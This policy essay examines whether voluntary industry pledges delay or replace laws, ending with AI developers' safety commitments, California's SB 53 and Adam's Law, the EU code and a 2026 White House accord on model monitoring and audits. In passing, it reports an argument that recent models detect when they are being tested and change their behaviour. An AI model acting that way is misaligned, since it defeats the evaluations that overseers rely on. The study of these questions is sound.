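The carmakers' regulation took just over two years from announcement to adoption. At that speed, a law announced in July 1998 would have been adopted in September 2000, about eight and a half years before the actual regulation. The other figures in the table give the time from the pledge to the law.

| Law that came later | Longest delay | Expected delay if the law had a 25 per cent chance | Expected delay if it had a 50 per cent chance |
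|---|---|---|---|
| American chemical plant security | 4 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| German energy tax | 4 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| EU limits on cars' carbon dioxide | 8.5 years | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| English calorie counts on menus | 10 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |

The figures for the chocolate label, the German heat rule and England's minimum alcohol price are still rising. None of these figures includes the harm from a law that passed in a weaker form, as the plant security law and the German tax did.

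### Whether the laws would have passed anyway

Sometimes a voluntary programme follows a law's failure. President Clinton proposed an energy tax in early 1993, dropped it by June amid industry opposition, and later that year announced a plan built largely on voluntary programmes. Those programmes cannot have caused the tax's defeat, since they came after it. Lyon argues that American governments usually turn to voluntary programmes because they cannot pass anything stronger. But he adds that firms have more reason to defeat a bill if they expect a subsidised programme to follow.

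Ministers who disliked regulation created the Responsibility Deal, so their reluctance probably explains both the Deal and the lack of laws. They did propose a minimum alcohol price while the Deal was running, but the pledges were only one of several arguments against that price. The German energy tax is also weak evidence that a pledge delayed a law, since the coalition in power in 1995 was unlikely to tax industry's energy use and the delay ended when voters removed that coalition. The heat rule is stronger evidence, because the government was already preparing it and explicitly set it aside in return for the declaration.

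Congress kept legislating during Responsible Care's early years, so that period offers no evidence that the pledge delayed or replaced a law. The evidence from the 2002 security bill is mixed. The bill had unanimous support in committee, but the industry's lobbying might have stopped it even without a voluntary code, and the Republicans, who were less keen on the bill, won the Senate that November.

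The carmakers' agreement is the most convincing case of delay. The Commission had threatened a law, accepted a pledge in its place, and carried out the threat when the pledge failed. Governments of countries that make cars would have fought a law in 1998, but they also fought the later one and won only extra time. But by 2007 climate change was a more prominent issue, and the missed target had strengthened the case for regulation. The pledge seems more likely to have delayed the law by three or four years than by eight.

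The evidence still supports the claim that the cocoa pledge replaced the bill, though this case is harder to judge. Harkin's earlier bills to ban imports made with child labour had died in committee, and the FDA had joined the industry in calling a label within a year unrealistic. But Engel's measure had won 72 per cent of the votes cast in the House and was attached to a spending bill that Congress had to pass in some form. It had a much better chance than an ordinary bill on child labour, and the companies' alarm suggests that they thought so too.

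It is unclear whether a government label would have protected children better than the pledge did. The FDA had no inspectors on Ivorian farms, and a government label could have failed in the same way as the private labels that chocolate companies later relied on. Those labels required visits to fewer than one farm in ten each year, and Nestlé reported in 2017 that farmers sent children away from the fields before inspectors arrived.

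A weak pledge can also be worth accepting if the law is unlikely to pass. If the protocol did a third as much good as the label would have done, accepting it was the better choice only if the label had less than a one in three chance of becoming law. Harkin and Engel could also have kept the label as a fallback by asking for a law that took effect automatically if the industry missed its 2005 deadline. Congress would then have voted while the newspaper reports were fresh, and the companies would have had four years to keep the law from taking effect.

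## What public pressure has won from AI developers

AI developers have made many of their promises about dangerous capabilities at the request of governments. They made a smaller number of concessions after pressure from employees, customers, campaigners or the families of users. These cover military work, police use of facial recognition, and children's use of chatbots. California has written much of what developers conceded on children and chatbots into law, after bargaining that resembled the negotiations over hen cages in Colorado.

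### Google's promise on weapons

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied software for it. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told staff it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by the American privacy group EPIC, committed the company not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights.

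The employees got most of what they wanted, although Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas. No law followed, but Congress was not close to restricting military AI in 2018, so there was no bill for Google's promise to help or hinder. The promise bound only Google, and the military still got the technology because the Pentagon found other contractors for Maven.

Google dropped the promise about weapons from its AI principles on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that the missing passage was headed "AI applications we will not pursue". A Google spokesperson answered the reporters' questions with a blog post saying that democracies should lead the development of AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google and three other developers contracts worth up to $200 million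 each.

Google kept the promise only while breaking it would have hurt the company, as Abito and colleagues would expect. In 2018 Google risked losing engineers it wanted to keep. By 2025 staff had less power. Google had fired about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel, and nobody outside the company could enforce the principles.

### The halts on police facial recognition

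Civil rights groups began pressing Amazon in 2018 to stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to the police. The American Civil Liberties Union tested the software that year and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots (Fortune, 2020). Some of Amazon's own investors joined the campaign. Amazon refused for two years, until a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 and protests spread across the country. Three companies then acted within four days of each other.

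| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop selling general-purpose facial recognition | In 2023 it agreed to supply face-matching software to the British government, and said this was consistent with its promise |
| Amazon | To stop police use of Rekognition for a year | In May 2021 it extended the halt indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Not to sell to US police until there was a national law | In 2024 it barred US police from using one of its AI services for facial recognition |

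Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules. Two Democratic senators, Cory Booker and Jeff Merkley, had already proposed in February to stop most federal use of the technology until Congress regulated it. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the Democrats' police reform bill would have limited federal officers' use of the technology and banned its use with body cameras. The House passed the reform bill in June 2020 and again in March 2021, but the Senate never passed it, and Amazon's year ended without a federal law.

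States and cities did more, although some had started before the companies. San Francisco stopped its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. Washington State passed a law in March 2020, with Microsoft's support, that permitted police use under conditions. Boston banned city use two weeks after Amazon's announcement, Portland, Oregon, followed in September, and Vermont stopped police use in October. Maine passed a strict law in 2021. The protests that moved the companies also moved these legislators, so the order of events is poor evidence that the companies' halts caused the laws.

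The halts are unlikely to have prevented a law either. Clearview AI, which sold face searches to many police forces, did not stop, so nobody could reasonably think the industry had solved the problem. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, pledges that covered only half an industry hardly reduced support for a law. The companies also gave up little by halting. When Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments, it said it was not selling it to them at the time.

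The campaign group Fight for the Future called Amazon's pause in selling facial recognition technology to police "nothing more than a public relations stunt", according to Next TV's *Amazon Suspends Sales of (Facial) Rekognition Tech to Police*. That is too harsh, since Amazon later made the pause indefinite, but the suspicion has some basis. A company that stops selling until there is a law will want one that lets it start again, while many campaigners wanted a ban. Both sides could therefore ask Congress to act while disagreeing about nearly everything the law should contain.

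Some of the laws did not last as long as the pledges. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval, then allowed it under conditions a year later. New Orleans also loosened a ban in 2022, as concern about violent crime grew.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and children

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son formed a relationship with one and died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died at 16, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death.

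Changes followed quickly. According to *California governor signs law to protect kids*, an Associated Press story carried in The Answer Detroit, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their accounts to a teenager's. Meta stopped its chatbots from talking to teenagers about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and inappropriate romance, and had the chatbots direct teenagers to expert help instead. In October, Character.AI said that from late November it would no longer let anyone under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters.

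Officials also put pressure on the companies. California's attorney general told OpenAI of "serious concerns" that September, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several companies, as Newsday reported. OpenAI had announced its parental controls about a week after the Raines sued and before the commission acted, so the lawsuit probably mattered more. The families' influence on Meta and Character.AI is much harder to separate from that of officials and the press.

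Unlike a boycott, a lawsuit can succeed even if the company's customers stay. New safeguards reduce the chance of another death and another claim, so a company has a commercial reason to add them whether or not a legislature is considering a bill. Their timing is therefore weak evidence about whether the company hoped to forestall one.

### The narrower law of 2025

California's legislature passed two chatbot bills in September 2025. The narrower one, SB 243, required companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies also had to tell minors that they were talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them. The stricter one, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, if the chatbots could foreseeably harm them.

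Technology companies lobbied hard against AB 1064, the stricter bill, and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists were among its opponents. In October, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the outcome as largely a win for the technology groups.

Newsom said he objected to the bill because it might end up barring minors from chatbots altogether. He did not argue that the companies had already fixed the problem, although OpenAI and Meta had announced new parental controls only weeks before. The companies may have used these concessions to avoid a stronger law, but lobbying and a milder bill that also awaited his decision explain the veto at least as well.

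Less than a day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. In *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written the vetoed bill, presented this as proof that AI companies would always put profits first. The announcement left the new controls for teenagers in place, but it showed legislators how freely a company could loosen limits it had set for itself.

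### Two ballot measures become one

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored the vetoed bill, proposed a similar ballot measure. In December 2025 OpenAI responded with its own, which largely repeated SB 243. Each measure provided that if both passed, the one with more votes would take effect, according to CalMatters (2026).

Under that clause, a mild measure could defeat a strict one even if voters approved both. If 56 per cent approved the strict measure and 60 per cent approved the mild one, only the mild one would become law. OpenAI would not have needed to persuade anyone to vote against protecting children. Critics called the move manipulative.

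OpenAI also had a reason to settle, because a public fight with Common Sense Media, a children's charity, would have been expensive and OpenAI might have lost. In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children. The merged proposal left out Common Sense Media's plan to bar minors from chatbots capable of erotic talk, as well as a ban on smartphones in schools.

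Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, welcomed what the group described as OpenAI's full support. Other campaigners objected to the terms and the process. In March, EPIC (2026) joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospital stays.

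Another problem was that the measure would have amended the state constitution, so legislators could not have changed its rules without going back to the voters. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, said this would make the rules unnecessarily hard to update. Because the technology changes every few months, a weak rule in the constitution could have been worse than no rule.

By the spring the sponsors had put the measure on hold and gone to the legislature instead. OpenAI pledged $10 million to a coalition that would campaign there. Several children's groups said that when the coalition approached them, they had not known how closely the company was involved, and at least two left.

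### Adam's Law

The result was SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, 11 months after vetoing AB 1064. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) lists it as Chapter 190 of that year's statutes.

OpenAI supported the bill. Its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), said that the bill built on safety measures the company had long backed. A comparison supports part of that claim.

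| Subject | What OpenAI already did | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Estimated users' ages and gave those under 18 a separate version | Every operator must establish whether users are children |
| Parents | Offered controls, and alerts in high-risk situations | Time limits and other defaults that only a parent can change, and notice to parents of a credible, imminent threat of self-harm |
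| Harmful replies | Forbade romance with teenagers and encouragement of emotional dependence in its own rules | Reasonable measures against these and other harms, with liability for failing to take them |
| Outside checks | Backed independent audits in the ballot measure | Independent audits, with findings sent to the attorney general |
| Remedy | None beyond existing law | A right for families to sue over some violations |

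The provisions in the first three rows mostly codify what OpenAI, the largest company, had begun to do. Those in the last two rows change its legal position, since it could have rewritten its own rules at any time.

OpenAI took its largest step, however, only 13 days before the legislature's final vote, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. By then the company had been negotiating over the bill and could see roughly what the law would require, so the product may have been early compliance. The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 are better evidence that a concession helped lead to regulation, because they were in use for most of a year while legislators were deciding what to require.

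Companies also used the negotiations to limit the law. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks, which were sometimes tense. Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law on the ground that it does not allow users under 18.

On 28 August, three days before the final vote, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. OpenAI's letter of support is dated the same day. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) relays a Politico report that Altman had tried to reach the governor that week, but a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly. It is therefore unknown whether the amendment won OpenAI's support. The bill's liability provisions would cost a company facing several lawsuits more than any other part of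 the bill, and OpenAI's public statements hardly mention them.

The ballot threat probably helped start the negotiations, as it did for some egg laws, but it had faded by the end. The sponsors had stopped pursuing their measure months before 25 June, the state's deadline for deciding whether a measure qualified for the November election. The lawsuits continued, the votes were nearly unanimous, and the parents of a named victim backed the bill, so OpenAI had more to lose by opposing a law in 2026 than in 2025.

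OpenAI also had something to gain, because if other states copy a law it helped to write, it gets close to having the same rule in every state. A year earlier, it had supported the goal of a moratorium on state AI laws because different rules in each state would be hard to follow. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) said instead that California could set a strong standard while the federal government did nothing.

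Adam's Law could become a minimum for other states, or technology companies could offer those states weaker bills that look similar. Cosmetics companies did this with the Illinois microbead law, which contained a loophole they could use. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) found that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot rules that exempted some of their key products.

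### The boycott over the Pentagon contract

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. The Trump administration rejected the limits and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, accused OpenAI of agreeing to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose", including mass surveillance and killer robots (Euronews, 2026). Demonstrators gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that the contract contained technical safeguards but conceded that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

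OpenAI then changed the terms of the deal to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* attributes the change to the backlash, and reports that users were moving to Anthropic. The campaign had wanted OpenAI to abandon the deal, but won only an amendment. Employees and commentators also criticised the deal in the same few days, and nobody has shown how much of the change was due to lost customers.

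The episode fits Egorov and Harstad's argument that boycotts work best where customers can easily switch. A ChatGPT user can open an account with a competitor in a minute, and one competitor had just taken the position the boycotters wanted. Military customers may still matter more to OpenAI than the boycotters do. The public also cannot easily check how the Pentagon uses a model on classified networks, so it would be hard to tell if the concession had failed.

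In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would put limits similar to Anthropic's on the Defense Department. This is the clearest case of a bill following an AI company's stated limits, although no campaign had pressured Anthropic into setting them. The government's rejection of those limits created the demand for a law, and few legislators would have had reason to propose one if the Pentagon had quietly accepted them.

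### Protests and watchdogs

Campaigns against the development of more powerful AI have won much less. In September 2025 one man began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that it stop the race to build such systems. Two others went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more powerful models if its competitors did too. All three ended their strikes without an agreement. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if everyone joined, which is close to what the London strikers wanted, but there is no evidence that they influenced him. Members of Stop AI have been arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and the company has not accepted their demand to stop developing artificial general intelligence.

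These protesters asked for more than the parents did. Parental controls were a minor concession for OpenAI, but halting its main research would threaten its whole business, and no single company could halt without letting its rivals get ahead. A small protest could not do comparable harm to a company that refused.

Watchdog groups have tried to hold AI companies to their existing promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its own safety framework required for a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, although it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The group won no change to the release, but it could also allege a breach of California law, which let it take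 the complaint beyond the press.

Campaigners had more success with OpenAI's corporate structure. The company planned to end its founding nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees and charities urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Both states accepted a restructuring that October, after the company promised the nonprofit roughly a quarter of its assets.

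The campaigners did not need a new law, because both officials already had legal power over charities and could put OpenAI's promises in signed agreements. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the board of the business. OpenAI had appointed the second of the other two, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, about six weeks before the deadline in its agreement with California.

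## AI safety commitments in state, European and US federal law

AI developers have promised several governments that they will test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and hold back any they cannot make safe. California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these promises into legal duties. The US federal government obtained promises in 2023 and 2026, but Congress has passed no law to enforce them.

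### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have both staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, and to publish what each model could and couldn't do. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.)

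*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports that the companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Biden issued such a rule months later, in October 2023, ordering developers to give the government the results of safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that state laws later adopted. The voluntary commitments remained in place after President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

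Companies were also writing their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for it. If a model reaches a set level of that capability, the company must add specified safeguards before developing or deploying it further.

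At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies signed later. By the end of 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework.

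### How well companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company earned a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had carried out.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 items, and Apple lowest at 13 per cent, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores.

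Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent. This commitment had three items, covering cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero, while the other eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, did not.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a firm with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and several other companies did not mainly develop models. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company broke a promise, but stronger evidence that outsiders could not tell whether it had. A law requiring disclosure could help outsiders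 check.

Some lapses are easier to establish. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, then missed its May deadline for the final version.

In April 2025, OpenAI openly weakened its framework. It said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which made part of its pledge depend on what its least careful competitor did. It also stopped treating a model's power to persuade people as one of the risks the framework tracks. No law in force at the time prevented either change.

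### The California bill that Newsom vetoed

California's legislature had tried to turn these promises into law in 2024. SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass deaths or comparable damage.

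Wiener used the companies' promises as an argument for the bill. When OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, saying that such rules should come from the federal government, Wiener replied that the bill asked the large developers to do "what they've already committed to doing". The companies had committed to safety testing, but not to the bill's shutdown requirement or audits, and no earlier promise had given California's attorney general power to sue.

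Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several, including one that limited most fines to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not argue that the companies' voluntary commitments made a law unnecessary, so the veto is weak evidence that those commitments stopped the bill. Wiener responded that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

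### What the state laws took from the frameworks

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on those recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the first one, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

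Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework and must publish and follow it. The Midas Project relied on this duty in its complaint against OpenAI. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with terms closer to those of SB 1047. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul at first proposed replacing almost all of the text with California's, but she signed the act in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to amendments that removed the ban on release and cut the fines by 90%. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

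The table compares these laws with the earlier promises and with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act.

| | What companies had promised | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | To publish one | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Follow one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
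| Outside testing | To let outsiders test new models | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Largely as in California | Required, with exceptions |
| Incidents | To share information, with no deadline | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing in the joint commitments | Protection for staff who work on these risks | No provision | No retaliation against staff who inform the AI Office |
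| Models that are too dangerous | Not to develop or deploy them | Left to the company's framework | Left to the company's framework | Not to proceed unless the company judges the risk acceptable |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million a violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

The first row of the table comes almost unchanged from the frameworks. Legislators added the reporting deadlines, the fines and, in California, the whistleblower protection. SB 53 also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

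Both states left out the most demanding parts of SB 1047. Neither law requires a shutdown capability or sets its own limit on what a company may release. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote.

### A promise that the company can rewrite

A company that is legally required to follow its own framework can still drop a commitment by revising the framework. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic revised its framework. It had previously committed not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment, explaining that stopping alone made little sense while its competitors continued. SB 53 allowed this, as long as the company published the new version and its reasons for the change within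 30 days.

The law also puts a company at more legal risk if it makes more safety commitments. If one developer promises to test for four dangerous capabilities, another promises to test for two, and both test for two, only the first has broken the law. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less, although journalists and rivals could easily criticise a framework that promised little.

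Since January 2026, AI developers can no longer quietly ignore their published frameworks in California, though they still decide what those frameworks contain. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) understates this change when it describes voluntary commitments as the governance that operates in practice for the most capable AI systems. The paper also argues that disclosure becomes less useful as models improve, because recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. If so, a company could follow SB 53 faithfully and still unknowingly publish misleading results.

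### Whether existing practice made the laws easier to pass

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said that the bill would formalise practices it and many other developers already followed, and that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic, which had already spent money to change its practices, was thus arguing for a law that would bind its rivals. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, likewise argued that the act mostly required what the large developers had said they would do.

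In August 2025 OpenAI tried to use its existing voluntary commitments to satisfy state rules. It asked Newsom to treat companies as complying if they had signed the EU's code or agreed to safety testing with the federal government. California didn't grant this general exemption, and OpenAI did not fight SB 53 as it had fought SB 1047.

The two California bills allow an unusually close comparison because they had the same author, went to the same governor and affected many of the same companies. Newsom signed the bill that mainly codified existing practice after vetoing the one that went well beyond it. But by 2025 he also had the expert group's advice, and Trump had rescinded the federal reporting rule, which strengthened the case for state action.

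It is harder to show that existing practice limited how far the laws went. The companies' frameworks gave legislators a convenient standard to adopt, and both states' final laws stayed close to it. But New York's legislature had passed a much stronger bill while the same frameworks were in place, and Hochul weakened it afterwards. She said the final law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark" for the two states. Industry lobbying and the governors' wish for similar rules explain the weakening at least as well as the companies' promises do.

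### The European code

In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of large general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. They worried that the rules would burden young European companies such as France's Mistral. The European Parliament refused, and the final act put legal duties on every developer of such models, with extra duties for developers of the most powerful ones.

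The act describes the extra duties broadly. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems from attack. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to fill in the details, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter follows the company frameworks in using capability thresholds and tying safeguards to them.

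Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the act. Meta's refusal only changed how it has to prove its compliance, whereas refusing to join an ordinary industry pledge would have left a major company uncovered.

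The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $300 million, as much as California could seek for 300 violations. The code is also stricter about outside testing. A developer must normally have independent evaluators test a powerful model, unless it cannot find qualified evaluators or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

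The EU kept the companies' methods but gave officials the power to question the results. A developer must give the AI Office its framework and a report on each powerful model. In California, a company publishes its framework and the attorney general can sue if the company violates it, but no official reviews whether the framework is adequate.

### The White House accord of 2026

At the US federal level, companies' AI safety promises still have no law behind them. In the summer of 2026, a series of hacking incidents involving AI models alarmed the public. One was an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over that attack cite California's SB 53 to argue that the company can't escape blame on the grounds that its system acted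 autonomously. By then, several chief executives were calling for slower AI development.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* sets out the four layers of control that each company accepted:

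1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the teams and receives the auditors' reports

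NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The clearest way the accord goes beyond SB 53 is the outside audit, which Wiener had given up to get that law passed. But the accord has no thresholds, and nothing in the four layers stops a company from releasing a model that fails its audit.

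Six companies signed, fewer than in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the earlier commitments, did not sign, although Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it. The accord leaves room for a law, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes its line that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". This wording is weaker than that of the 2023 commitments, which companies made on the assumption that regulation would eventually replace them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord to reporters as "a start".

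The original text contained no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on a timetable with them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must have an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of the year, with no penalty for missing the date. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so companies will hire their auditors before settling the standards for the controls those auditors must check.

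The accord's dates still make it easier to judge, as the 2020 deadline did for the deforestation pledges. By January anyone will be able to check whether six companies have named an auditor. The quality of the audits will be much harder to judge unless the companies publish the results.

### Why the Senate did not pass Warner's bill

Earlier on the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent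 threat to national security.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected.

The bill died at about the time of the accord, but Cruz gave other reasons for opposing the bill. According to Roll Call, he said that it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the "patchwork of state laws", and said that Congress should not legislate hastily or behind closed doors. He was working on a separate bill on catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

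The timing supports Cruz, though publicly stated reasons may not be the real ones. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators were already disagreeing on 11 September over how far a bill should go. A few days later, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. On the morning of 29 September, before the accord was announced, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Even without the accord, the bill would probably have failed that day.

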